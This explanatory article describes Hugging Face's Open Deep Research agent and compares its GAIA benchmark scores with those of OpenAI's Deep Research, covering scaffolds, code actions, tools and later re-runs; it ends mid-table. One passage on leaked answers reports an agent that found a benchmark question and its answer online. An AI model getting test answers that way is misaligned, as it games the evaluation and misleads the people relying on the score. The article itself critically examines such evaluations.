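# Hugging Face's Open Deep Research: a one-day open replication of OpenAI's research agent

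## What OpenAI launched and what Hugging Face set out to copy

Open Deep Research is an open-source AI research agent that Hugging Face released on 4 February 2025. Its developers built it in about a day as a copy of Deep Research, a closed product that OpenAI had launched on 2 February. Both programs take a question, work through web pages and files over many steps, and return an answer. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short, checkable answers, Open Deep Research scored 55.15% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36%.

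Hugging Face runs the main public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It was independent at the time, but Nvidia has since agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, as Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September 2026. Google used the name Deep Research before OpenAI did, giving it in December 2024 to a similar feature of its Gemini assistant, which Citron (2024) described in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

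### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or run a calculation. To turn it into an agent, developers put it in a loop. A control program gives the model the user's question and a list of tools, and the model writes out an action, such as a search query. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

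The prompts, the tools and the control code, which are everything in this loop except the model, make up the scaffold. Hugging Face calls this an "agent framework". *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), the post that announced the project, defines the term as a layer on top of a model that makes it execute actions and organises its work into steps. Researchers who test agents often treat the model and the scaffold as parts that can each be swapped for another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, lists Open Deep Research purely as a scaffold and reports its results with several different models.

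A scaffold is easier to copy than a model. It is ordinary software, and a competent programmer who knows roughly what it should do can write another one. A model's abilities are encoded in its parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can reconstruct those from a description of what the model does.

### OpenAI's Deep Research at launch

OpenAI released Deep Research as a mode inside ChatGPT. The user selects it, types a request and can attach files. The agent works for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations, while a sidebar shows the steps it took and the sources it used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent could still invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

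OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month tier, with a limit of 100 queries a month. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* attributed the limit to the high cost of computation. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got access on 5 February, a day after Hugging Face published its copy, and subscribers to the cheaper Plus tier got it on 25 February.

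The agent ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had trained this version further for web browsing and data analysis. The launch post described the method briefly. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the wider release three weeks later, gave a somewhat fuller account.

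According to the system card, OpenAI created new datasets of browsing tasks to train the model. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were more open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. The model attempted these tasks, and another model graded its responses against the answer or the rubric. This is reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model's parameters to make behaviour that earned high grades more likely. The model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, to use Python for calculations and graphs, and to combine material from many websites. OpenAI added that the model had learned to plan a sequence of steps and to backtrack in response to what it found.

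So the training produced a different model rather than better instructions for an existing one. An outsider with all of OpenAI's prompts and control code would have had the scaffold, but would still have needed the new parameters to run the agent.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, contrasted Deep Research with the more common way to build agents, which Tobin had tried at a startup. In that approach, the developer decides the overall order of the steps by drawing a graph of operations, with a language model at some of the nodes. Tobin said this gets a prototype working quickly but fails in real use because nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet. He added that the models at the nodes make mediocre decisions because they were trained for something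 else. When the interviewer asked whether Deep Research needed such a graph, Fulford replied, "It's all driven by the model itself."

Fulford and Tobin were promoting their own product, and the evidence OpenAI published does not show how much the special training contributed. Fulford credited a good part of the agent's analytical ability to the underlying o3. The launch post compares Deep Research's GAIA results with those of the previous best system, but gives no score for an ordinary o3 with the same tools, which would help isolate the effect of the training. The training clearly took far longer than a day. Fulford said the work began about a year before the interview, when she and a colleague, Yash Patil, built a first demo.

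OpenAI's agent had a scaffold that included a browsing tool, a Python tool, a second model (o3-mini) that summarised the main model's reasoning for the user, and a system-level blocklist that restricted some of what the agent could do. OpenAI published little about how these parts fitted together, and Hugging Face noticed this gap.

### The GAIA benchmark

Hugging Face had also helped make GAIA, the benchmark on which OpenAI reported its result. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, an early open-source agent project, introduced it in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). Two of the six authors, Clémentine Fourrier and company co-founder Thomas Wolf, were at Hugging Face.

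GAIA (General AI Assistants) is a benchmark of questions that are conceptually simple for a person but tedious, because the answer takes several steps of looking things up, reading files or calculating. Most benchmarks of the time were instead getting harder by requiring more expert knowledge. One of the easier GAIA questions requires finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Human annotators got 92% of the questions right, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins, then among the strongest systems available, got 15%.

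The 466 questions fall into three levels based on how many steps and tools the human annotators needed, so the levels are only a rough guide to how hard a question is for an AI system.

| Level | What a question typically needs | All questions | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and no more than 5 steps | 146 | 53 |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, combining several tools | 245 | 86 |
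| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 26 |

The last column covers the validation set, the part of GAIA whose answers its makers published so that developers could test their own systems. They withheld the other answers for a public leaderboard. Mialon and colleagues give the split as 166 and 300, but the set researchers use has 165 questions with published answers and 301 without, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts. The breakdown of the 165 by level comes from *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on agents that reuse past experience. OpenAI and Hugging Face both reported their headline scores on the validation set.

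A program tidies the formatting of the agent's answer and checks whether it matches the single correct one, which is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Near misses get no credit. To keep the questions unambiguous, two further annotators answered each one independently, and any on which people disagreed were corrected or dropped. Only 68% of the questions passed this check unchanged.

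The program scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit, while forty minutes of sound research gets none if one item in the answer is wrong. GAIA also doesn't test the long reports with citations that were OpenAI's main selling point. It measures whether an agent can find and combine facts, which is necessary for a good report but not enough.

Hugging Face illustrated the difficulty with a question about fruit. It asks which fruits in a 2008 painting, "Embroidery from Uzbekistan", also appeared on the breakfast menu of a certain ocean liner in October 1949. The question does not name the ship, and identifies it only as the one that later served as a floating prop in the film "The Last Voyage". To answer, an agent has to:

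- find a picture of the painting and recognise the fruits in it
- work out which ship the film-makers used
- find that ship's breakfast menu for the right month
- keep only the fruits that are in both places, and list them clockwise as they lie in the painting, starting from 12 o'clock, in the plural and with commas between them

A single search can't answer this question. The agent has to identify the ship before it can look for the menu, and if it gets the ship wrong, its work on the menu is wasted. It also needs some way to see the painting, since a text list of the fruits would not give their arrangement. A language model without tools would have to have memorised a breakfast menu from 1949, whereas a person with a search engine and some patience would know at once what to do.

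### The one-day sprint

OpenAI presented Deep Research in a livestream from Tokyo that began at 4 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 2 February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces surprise ‘Deep Research’ stream tonight* (2025). It was already Monday in Tokyo (9 a.m.) and Paris (1 a.m.), so some accounts date the launch to 3 February. Hugging Face likewise wrote on Tuesday 4 February that OpenAI had released the product "yesterday".

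The post calls the project a "24-hour mission" at the start and a "24h+ reproduction sprint" when it reaches the results. The second phrase is safer because, going by the two dates, the team had up to about two days between OpenAI's livestream and its own publication. It also had a head start from building on smolagents, Hugging Face's existing library for making agents, and borrowing browsing and file-reading tools from a Microsoft project.

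Aymeric Roucher led the work, Futurism reported. The team aimed to reproduce OpenAI's results and publish the framework needed to do so. It hoped that anyone could eventually run such an agent at home with any model they preferred.

Hugging Face's post described Deep Research as a language model, which could be any from OpenAI's current list, plus an internal framework that guides it to use tools. The post said that powerful models such as DeepSeek's R1 were already free to download, but that OpenAI had said little about its framework. On that view, the framework was the missing piece, and a small team could write one quickly. But OpenAI says Deep Research uses a specific version of o3 trained for this job. If that is right, much of what Hugging Face lacked was in the model, and work on the framework could not supply it.

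The team had grounds for thinking that scaffolds matter a great deal. In its earlier comparison of several leading models with and without smolagents, the scaffold raised scores by up to 60 points. The post also compares GPT-4 without any scaffold, which scored under 7% on GAIA's validation set, with Deep Research, which scored 67.36%. This is weaker evidence, because the models differ as well as the scaffolds, and GPT-4 was almost two years old. Better tools helped GPT-4 but left it far below 67%. When Mialon and colleagues gave it plugins in 2023, choosing them by hand for each question, it reached only 15% on the benchmark as a whole.

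Hugging Face called Deep Research "a massive achievement" and described its own version as a work in progress that would take time to complete. It stressed the browser as the main shortfall. Open Deep Research could read web pages only as text, and the team thought full parity would need something closer to Operator, the OpenAI agent that clicks and types in a browser as a person does. The team also had yet to test the agent properly with open models. Roucher told Ars Technica that it "worked well" with o1, one of OpenAI's closed models, so the open part of the project at this stage was the scaffold around the model.

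The next steps in the post were a browser that works from images of the page, agents that can operate a mouse and keyboard, and trials with other models. They did not include training a model for research tasks, and the newsletter *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek* described the project as an attempt to replicate OpenAI's work "not including training".

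## How the agent works: actions written as code, and borrowed tools

Open Deep Research is a short program because Hugging Face's smolagents library runs the agent loop for it. The library's core logic is about a thousand lines of code, according to its documentation page, and developers can use it with almost any language model.

On top of this, the team wrote a script that sets up two agents, a manager and a search agent. The manager receives the question, writes its actions as Python programs and gives the final answer. The search agent browses the web. The manager calls the search agent as a function, like any other tool, and passes it a request. The manager is instructed to write the request as a full sentence with plenty of context, not a few keywords.

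### One question from start to finish

Gulati (2025), in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*, set out the launch-week code and ran it on a GAIA question about clownfish, the species in the film "Finding Nemo". The question asks where the US Geological Survey had found the fish living outside its native range before 2020, and wants the answer as zip codes. A run goes like this:

1. The library sends the model the question, the manager's instructions and a description of each tool.
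2. The model writes a plan. In Gulati's run the plan was to confirm the species, have the search agent find the Survey's records, extract the locations, look up their zip codes and format the list.
3. The model writes a short Python program as its next action, for example one that asks the search agent for the Survey's records.
4. The library executes the program. When it reaches the call to the search agent, that agent starts a loop of its own, searching and opening pages until it has something to report.
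5. The library adds the program's output, or its error message, to the text the manager reads, and the model writes another program.
6. When the model has an answer, it calls a function named `final_answer` and the loop ends.

The manager can take at most 12 steps, and the search agent at most 20 for each request. Both make a new plan every four steps. Gulati's run took 2 minutes and 24 seconds and returned the correct zip code, 34689. It used about 45,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and cost roughly 6 cents. He ran it on o3-mini, a cheaper model than the one used for the headline score.

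Hugging Face had worked out this design well before the sprint. *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (July 2024) describes an earlier agent with the same two parts, built on the library that later became smolagents. According to the post, most of what an agent reads on the web is useless for the question at hand, so a separate search agent can read all of it and pass on only the useful part, which keeps the manager's text short.

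According to the 2024 post, at regular intervals the model also lists the facts it has and the facts it still needs, then writes a plan from them. Scores went up when the team stopped showing the model its previous plan. The team's explanation was that a model tends to reuse a plan it is given, even when the plan needs rethinking.

### Code actions and JSON tool calls

Most agents act through JSON tool calls. The model writes a record naming a tool and its arguments, the scaffold runs the tool, and the model reads the result before writing the next record. A code agent writes a program instead, so it can call several tools in one action, repeat a call in a loop, and store a result in a variable for later. It can also use existing Python libraries, so developers don't have to build a special tool for every task.

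Hugging Face took the case for code from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples, which The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* also describes, compares the price of a smartphone in different countries. For each country, the agent has to look up the price, the exchange rate and the tax, then do some arithmetic. If there are four countries and each needs five actions, an agent that makes one JSON call per step needs 20 steps, and one that could make four calls at once would still need five. A code agent can write one program that loops over the countries. Each step saved is one less call to the model, and those calls are usually the main cost of running an agent.

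Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code gave the best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code, about 28% fewer than the 7.6 it took with JSON. Hugging Face's launch post says that code needs 30% fewer steps "on average", but the paper gives 30% as the maximum reduction.

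The benefit also depended on the model. Claude Instant, a small model from Anthropic, did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%), and no open model reached 16% in any format. Stronger models tended to gain more from code, which is encouraging for an agent built on o1, a newer and more capable model than any in the study.

The fruit question from GAIA shows what a code action could look like. This is a simplified sketch, not a program from an actual run:

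```python
ship = search_agent("Which ocean liner served as a prop in 'The Last Voyage'?")
menu = search_agent(f"Which fruits were on {ship}'s breakfast menu in October 1949?")
image = search_agent("Find a picture of the 2008 painting 'Embroidery from Uzbekistan'.")

fruits = look_at(image, "List the fruits clockwise from 12 o'clock, as plurals.")
answer = [fruit for fruit in fruits if fruit in menu]
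final_answer(", ".join(answer))
```

The second line reuses the ship's name, and the fifth keeps the fruits that are also on the menu, in the order they appear in the painting. In a real run, the search agent returns a written report rather than a list, so the model would probably print each result and read it before writing more code. If the first search named the wrong ship, a single long program would go on to look for the wrong menu.

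Writing actions as code helps less when the model has to read one result before choosing the next action, as it does in most browsing. Hugging Face therefore made only the manager in Open Deep Research a code agent. The search agent uses JSON tool calls, which Hugging Face said still work well for strictly sequential tasks such as scrolling down a page and then opening another.

### The borrowed tools

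The search agent's browser works entirely in text. It downloads a page, converts it to text with simple formatting marks, and cuts the text into screenfuls. In the version of the project's script that cnblogs' *smolagents(and its deep research)* reproduced in June 2025, a screenful is about 5,000 characters. The agent can:

- search Google, optionally limiting the results to one year
- open a page, or get the transcript of a YouTube video
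- scroll up and down, and find a phrase on the page
- open an archived copy of a page from close to a given date, which helps with questions about how a page looked in the past

The other borrowed tool, which both agents have, is a file reader that turns documents such as PDFs into text. In the 2024 version, the manager could also give the tool a question and get back only the answer. The June 2025 script adds a tool that answers questions about images.

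Hugging Face credited the browser and the file reader to Magentic-One, an open-source agent from Microsoft Research, and said it had changed them little. Comments in the browser code trace it to an older source, AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. They describe the code as "shamelessly stolen" from the AutoGen team and link to a version labelled 1 March. Hugging Face was already using AutoGen's browser and file reader in July 2024, when it wrote that they had saved it weeks of development.

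Magentic-One came out in November 2024 with a more capable browser. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works from screenshots and can click and type in Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome. Open Deep Research has the older, simpler browser. The sprint therefore started from a browser, a file reader and a two-agent design that Hugging Face had been using for at least seven months.

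The team also prepared some of the test files by hand. According to Hugging Face's *Open Deep Research*, the project's instructions for users, the team took a screenshot of each single-page PDF and spreadsheet and saved it beside the original. The agent loaded the screenshot instead of the file. Hugging Face shared the prepared files so that others could reproduce its result, but running the agent on GAIA's original files is a slightly different test.

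### The choice of o1

OpenAI's closed model o1 wrote the plans and programs. Open Deep Research used it through an API, a paid connection that lets one program use another company's model. The project's instructions name o1 as the default, although The Decoder reported that Hugging Face relied on open-source models. The June 2025 script sets o1's reasoning effort to high.

The launch post doesn't explain the choice of o1 in detail. It says the team wanted to see what would happen if it put "our current top LLM" into an agent framework. The team couldn't use o3 because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. o1 was closely related to the model in Deep Research, since OpenAI had trained both with the same reinforcement learning methods, but it lacked the additional training on browsing tasks.

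Users can switch to another model by changing one setting. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the same scaffold scored from 19.4% to 62.8% depending on the model.

### How much of the score came from code

Magentic-One had scored about 46% on GAIA's validation set, and Hugging Face said its own rise to 55.15% was "due mostly" to writing actions in code. The team based this on an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. When they switched to an agent that wrote its actions in JSON, the score of "the same setup" fell to an average of 33%.

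The 22-point drop is a loss of about 36 questions out of 165, too many to put down to luck. Hugging Face did not publish the number of runs or the settings, and the missing settings matter more. The search agent already used JSON, so the switch presumably affected the manager, whose programs also did the agent's calculations and data processing. The 2024 agent had no separate tool for running Python because it didn't need one. If the JSON version in the ablation had none either, it also lost the ability to run calculations and process data in code, and the drop overstates the effect of the format.

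The ablation also fits poorly with the claim about Magentic-One. If the format of actions were the main difference between the two systems, Hugging Face's JSON version should have scored close to 46%, but it scored 13 points lower. Magentic-One could also write and run programs. Its lead agent gives instructions in ordinary language to four others, including one that writes code and one that runs it. In tests on GAIA, removing the coding agents cut its performance by 21%.

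The two systems also used different models. *AutoAgent* (2025), a paper about another agent, lists Magentic-One's scores from the GAIA leaderboard. Here they are beside Hugging Face's:

| System | How the lead agent acts | Model | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Instructions to other agents | GPT-4o | 36.97% |
| Magentic-One | Instructions to other agents | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning and coding | 46.06% |
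| Hugging Face's agent, July 2024 | Code | GPT-4o | 44.24% |
| Open Deep Research | Code | o1 | 55.15% |

Magentic-One got 15 more correct answers when it used o1-preview, an early version of o1, for part of its work. Open Deep Research, which used the full o1 throughout, got another 15 on top of that. Hugging Face's own agent improved by 18 answers between July 2024 and February 2025. It wrote its actions in code both times, so the gain can't be due to code, but it could be due to the change of model.

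The two systems that ran on GPT-4o make a fairer comparison. Hugging Face's agent led Magentic-One by 7 points on the validation set, which supports the team's explanation. On GAIA's hidden test questions it led by only 1 point, 33.3% to 32.3%, and the margin of error on each score was more than 5 points.

Other agents' results are mixed. The leader on GAIA in December 2024, h2oGPTe, was also built around code. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, credits its simple design, but h2oGPTe also took a majority vote over three attempts. AutoAgent used structured tool calls with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got the same 55.15% as Open Deep Research. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on another agent, lists a second smolagents entry that used o1 and scored 49.7%, so details of the setup can change the score by several points even when the library and main model stay the same.

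Code actions probably helped, but the stronger model is at least as good an explanation for the rise over Magentic-One. Magentic-One's 46% may not have been the best open result to beat. AutoAgent's list of open-source systems includes Google's Langfun, which scored 54.55%, one fewer correct answer than Open Deep Research.

### Where the agent fails

The text browser can't click buttons or fill in forms. It also can't run JavaScript, which many sites need to display their content. Hugging Face had pointed out this JavaScript limitation in 2024. If a page puts its key information in a chart or behind a menu, the search agent may miss it.

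Letting a model write programs creates a security risk, because a faulty program could delete files or send private data elsewhere. Hugging Face's first defence, described in the 2024 post, was a restricted Python interpreter that stops at any operation the developer has not allowed. It also limits the number of operations, which prevents endless loops. The June 2025 script for Open Deep Research weakens this protection by letting the agent import any Python library. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* calls the risk low with well-known models from trusted providers, but says that the only secure way to run such code is to isolate it from the user's machine. Smolagents supports this through Docker, which runs programs in sealed-off containers, and through several cloud services.

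People who tried the public demo reported waiting in long queues, about an hour in one case, and then getting an error message. The model behind the demo could take in at most 128,000 tokens, but the agent had sent it 419,624 in one case and 709,582 in another. Code on Hugging Face that appears to be the demo's gives all the web tools to a single code agent. With no search agent to filter the pages, everything the agent reads is added to one growing text, which may be why the inputs became so large.

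## The GAIA scores compared, and what later runs found

Open Deep Research answered 91 of the 165 validation questions correctly, or 55.15%. OpenAI's 67.36% comes to about 111 questions, or 20 more. OpenAI published its results by level, and *OAgents* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study of which design choices matter in agents, reports Open Deep Research's results by level too.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
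|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, with o1 | 67.92% | 53.49% | 34.62% | 55.15% |
| Best earlier agent (h2oGPTe) | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, pass@1 | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.60% | 67.36% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, cons@64 | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

Pass@1 is the share of questions an agent gets right on a single attempt. For cons@64, the agent answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer, which removes some random mistakes. The pass@1 row is the fair comparison for Hugging Face's result. OpenAI's pass@1 score doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, so OpenAI probably averaged it over several runs.

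OpenAI's table lists the best earlier agent only as "Previous SOTA" (state of the art), but the scores match those that Zhu and colleagues list for h2oGPTe, the H2O.ai agent that led GAIA in December 2024. h2oGPTe ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Before either Deep Research was public, it had answered 14 more questions correctly than Open Deep Research later did, and its score was less than four points below OpenAI's. It had the advantage of voting over three attempts, which is presumably why Hugging Face could announce its own agent as "the best pass@1 solution submitted".

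Most of the gap is at Level 2. Open Deep Research correctly answered 46 of the 86 questions there, h2oGPTe answered 58 and OpenAI's agent about 59. At Level 1, Open Deep Research and h2oGPTe tied at 36 out of 53.

### How certain the gap is

With only 165 questions, luck can affect a benchmark score considerably. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/165), which is 3.9 points for Open Deep Research. The simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 47.6% to 62.7%. For OpenAI's agent, the same formula gives about 60.2% to 74.5%, though averaging over several runs would narrow this a little.

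OpenAI's agent scored 12.2 points higher, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 2 to 23 points. It was probably better at questions like these, even though the intervals for the two scores overlap. Its advantage could be anywhere from slight to very large.

Both agents answered the same questions, but that calculation treats them as if they had answered separate sets. A question-by-question comparison would be more informative. It would count only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong. If OpenAI's agent alone solved 25 questions and Hugging Face's alone solved 5, luck would be a very poor explanation for the difference of 20. If the split was 70 to 50, luck could plausibly account for the same difference. OpenAI published only percentages, so outsiders can't do this count.

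Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research in 24 Hours*, a repost of a press account, described Open Deep Research's results as "comparable" to those of OpenAI's agent, which was generous. Open Deep Research failed on 74 questions, over a third more than the roughly 54 that OpenAI's agent failed on. The Decoder was closer when it wrote that Hugging Face's system "still trails" OpenAI's.

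### Leaked answers and the missing test score

OpenAI found that GAIA's answers were "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites so its agent couldn't look them up. An agent without this block may search for an unusual phrase from a question and find a page that contains the answer.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led paper, found eight cases of this on AssistantBench, another benchmark of web research. One question asked which eatery open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays was closest to a Connecticut state park. The agent found the question and its answer (McDonald's) in a dataset on Hugging Face, then tried to confirm the answer. The paper did not examine its GAIA logs in this way, so its results don't show how often agents find GAIA answers.

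More answers also keep leaking. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question about fruit in a painting to illustrate how its agent works. A figure in the paper identifies the ship as the SS Île de France, lists the fruits in the painting and on the menu, and gives the answer (pears, bananas), so an agent that finds the paper can answer the question without finding the menu.

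A score on GAIA's hidden test set would be more trustworthy, but OpenAI did not report one, as Hugging Face pointed out in its launch post. Hugging Face's own 2024 agent scored 11 points lower on the test set than on the validation set.

Besides leaks, such a drop could occur because developers who test repeatedly on the same 165 questions tend to fit their prompts to them. In *OAgents*, planning tips drawn from logs of past errors raised the agent's score from 51.52% to 66.06%. If those errors were on the same questions, part of the gain would disappear on new ones.

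Even a clean test score would leave open which of the two agents writes better long reports.

### What happened when others ran it again

An agent can give different answers to the same question on different days because the model's output is partly random, search results change and web pages disappear. Zhu and colleagues re-ran Open Deep Research with o1 and got 49.70%, or 82 correct answers instead of 91. This result appears to be the second smolagents entry that *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists. The re-run got seven fewer questions right at Level 1 and two fewer at Level 3, while the Level 2 score stayed the same.

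Zhu and colleagues concluded that agent results are hard to reproduce. Their single re-run is weak evidence of a problem with Hugging Face's number in particular, since 49.70% is inside the simple interval around 55.15%. Chance could explain the drop, and so could some difference in the setup. (Their reference list credits LangChain's project of the same name, but the 55.15% they list is Hugging Face's score.)

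Zhu and colleagues also found that some developers had merged several runs and reported the result as pass@1. Allowing more attempts can raise the score considerably. OWL, another open-source agent, scored 58.18% under pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. When Zhu and colleagues ran OWL with one attempt per question, it scored 53.33%. Their own agent scored 66.67% with one attempt and 73.93% with three. Even their single-attempt rule was lenient, because the agent could try again if it returned nothing or said it was unable to determine the answer.

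### Princeton's runs with other models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran Open Deep Research with 15 model settings, each a model at a given level of reasoning effort, and listed the results on the leaderboard's page *HF Open Deep Research*. The team also built its own "generalist" scaffold on smolagents and ran it with many of the same models, so the two scaffolds can be compared on the same model.

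| Model setting | Open Deep Research | Princeton's generalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 62.80% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.58% | 30.30% |
| o4-mini, high | 55.76% | 54.55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.30% | 49.70% |
| o4-mini, low | 47.88% | 58.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.97% | 56.36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 35.76% | 64.24% |
| o3, medium | 32.73% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.91% | – |
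| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 30.91% | 70.91% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.48% | 36.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 28.48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 25.45% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.85% | 30.30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.39% | 32.73% |

Hugging Face's scaffold scored highest with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That run came within five points of OpenAI's February score, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

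The scaffold did much worse with open models, so a fully open version of the agent was far behind the headline score. With DeepSeek's R1, the open model Hugging Face had pointed to at launch, it scored 24.85%, less than half its score with o1.

Some of the other scores are hard to believe as measures of the models, and something other than ability probably lowered them. OpenAI's o3 scored 32.73%, 15 points below o4-mini at low effort, although o4-mini is a smaller and cheaper model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored half as much as Opus 4, the model it replaced. OpenAI's Deep Research, which ran on a specially trained version of o3, scored 67.36%, but its 35-point lead over o3 is probably not a reliable measure of what that training added.

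The Claude models show the largest effect of the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort solved 59 questions in Open Deep Research and 106 in the generalist agent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort, the scores on the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* come to 51 and 117 questions. Each figure comes from a single run, as the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page shows for most of these entries, and the team said that repeating most of its evaluations would have cost too much. The gaps of 47 and 66 questions are too large to come from luck, which can shift a score by several points.

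### Possible causes of the low scores

The appendix to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes several problems that could have lowered scores, though it doesn't tie any of them to these GAIA runs:

- Providers limit how many requests a customer can send. If an agent hits the limit and doesn't retry, it fails silently, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer.
- Anthropic's default spending cap was $5,000 a month even for its largest customers, and running many tests in parallel quickly reached the rate limits of every provider.
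- When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped an option that many scaffolds used to tell a model where to stop writing. Developers had to change their code before those models would work.

Silent failures are a weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's result than they would be for a run that ended early and cost little. Its run in Open Deep Research cost $535, about three times as much as its run in the generalist agent ($180), and solved fewer than half as many questions. The agent evidently did a lot of work, but most of it had no effect.

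The designs differ in ways that might matter here. Princeton's agent can take up to 200 steps, whereas Hugging Face's manager has 12 and its search agent 20 per request. Princeton's agent also has a tool for running operating system commands. A model that works in many small steps would run out of steps in Hugging Face's design, but this is a guess, and testing it would require reading the logs.

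Some independent evidence suggests that Claude and this scaffold are a poor match. *OAgents* includes baseline scores for six models. Its o1 baseline is identical at every level to the re-run of Open Deep Research, so the other baselines probably come from much the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's baseline is 38.18%, close to Princeton's 36.97%. With the improved search and file tools that Zhu and colleagues built, the same model rose to 58.79%, the largest gain of the six. Both teams got a low score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in what seems to be Hugging Face's design, and a far higher one after changing the scaffold.

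But the generalist agent also had a bad run. It scored 30.30% with Claude Opus 4 and 64.85% with the same model at high reasoning effort. More reasoning effort brought no improvement in 21 of the team's 36 comparisons across benchmarks, so the doubling looks more like a technical fault in the lower run than a benefit of more reasoning. A single row of the table is therefore not a precise measure of a scaffold.

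The GPT-4.1 runs show most clearly how much the score depends on who runs the agent. Princeton got 50.30% (83 questions correct), Zhang and colleagues reported 59.39% (98) in August 2026, and the baseline in *OAgents* is 44.20% (73). All three used nominally the same scaffold, or something close to it. Their 15-point spread is wider than the 12-point gap between Hugging Face and OpenAI.

Small parts of the setup could explain much of this. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the text browser with Jina Reader, a service that converts web pages into clean text, GPT-4.1's score rose from 44.20% to 51.52%. This result supports Hugging Face's view at launch that the browser was the agent's main weakness.

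Hugging Face's agent also compared poorly on cost. For each of its 15 runs, Princeton's generalist agent had a run with some model that was both cheaper and more accurate. For instance, Hugging Face's agent scored 62.80% with GPT-5 for $360, while Princeton's scored 64.24% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for $122.

### GAIA scores in 2026

Scores have since risen well above those of both February 2025 agents. Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, Alibaba and the company Darwinmind AI, changed how Hugging Face's agent makes two decisions. They had a separate call to the model screen search results without seeing the agent's full history, because they had found that models judge results less objectively when the results come from their own query. They also had another module check the reasoning behind the final answer one step at a time. With GPT-4.1, these changes raised the score from 59.39%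 to 67.88%, about the level of OpenAI's original agent.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, the same design answered 134 questions correctly, a score of 81.21%. It solved 17 of the 26 Level 3 questions, against 9 for Open Deep Research at launch. Zhang and colleagues call this the best result among open-source frameworks. Closed systems may have done better, and GAIA's official leaderboard uses the hidden questions, so a validation score doesn't translate directly into a rank there. Human annotators scored 92% on the benchmark as a whole.

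Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, to make better search decisions. It scored 63.64% in their scaffold, well above Hugging Face's score with o1. Hugging Face's hope of a capable agent at home seems realistic given this result, although reaching that score took both extra training and a better scaffold.

An agent can outscore OpenAI's on GAIA and still be worse at research. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from Zhang and colleagues reached 72.73% on GAIA, five points above OpenAI's original result. On BrowseComp, a harder benchmark that OpenAI researchers built from hard-to-find facts, it scored 25.0% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%.

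## How fast agent scaffolds spread, and what does not spread with them

Hugging Face's team wrote a few parts of Open Deep Research for the sprint, took most from public sources, and rented the rest.

| Source | Parts |
|---|---|
| Written or prepared for the sprint | The script that sets up the agents and runs them on GAIA, small changes to the tools, screenshots of some test files, the public demo |
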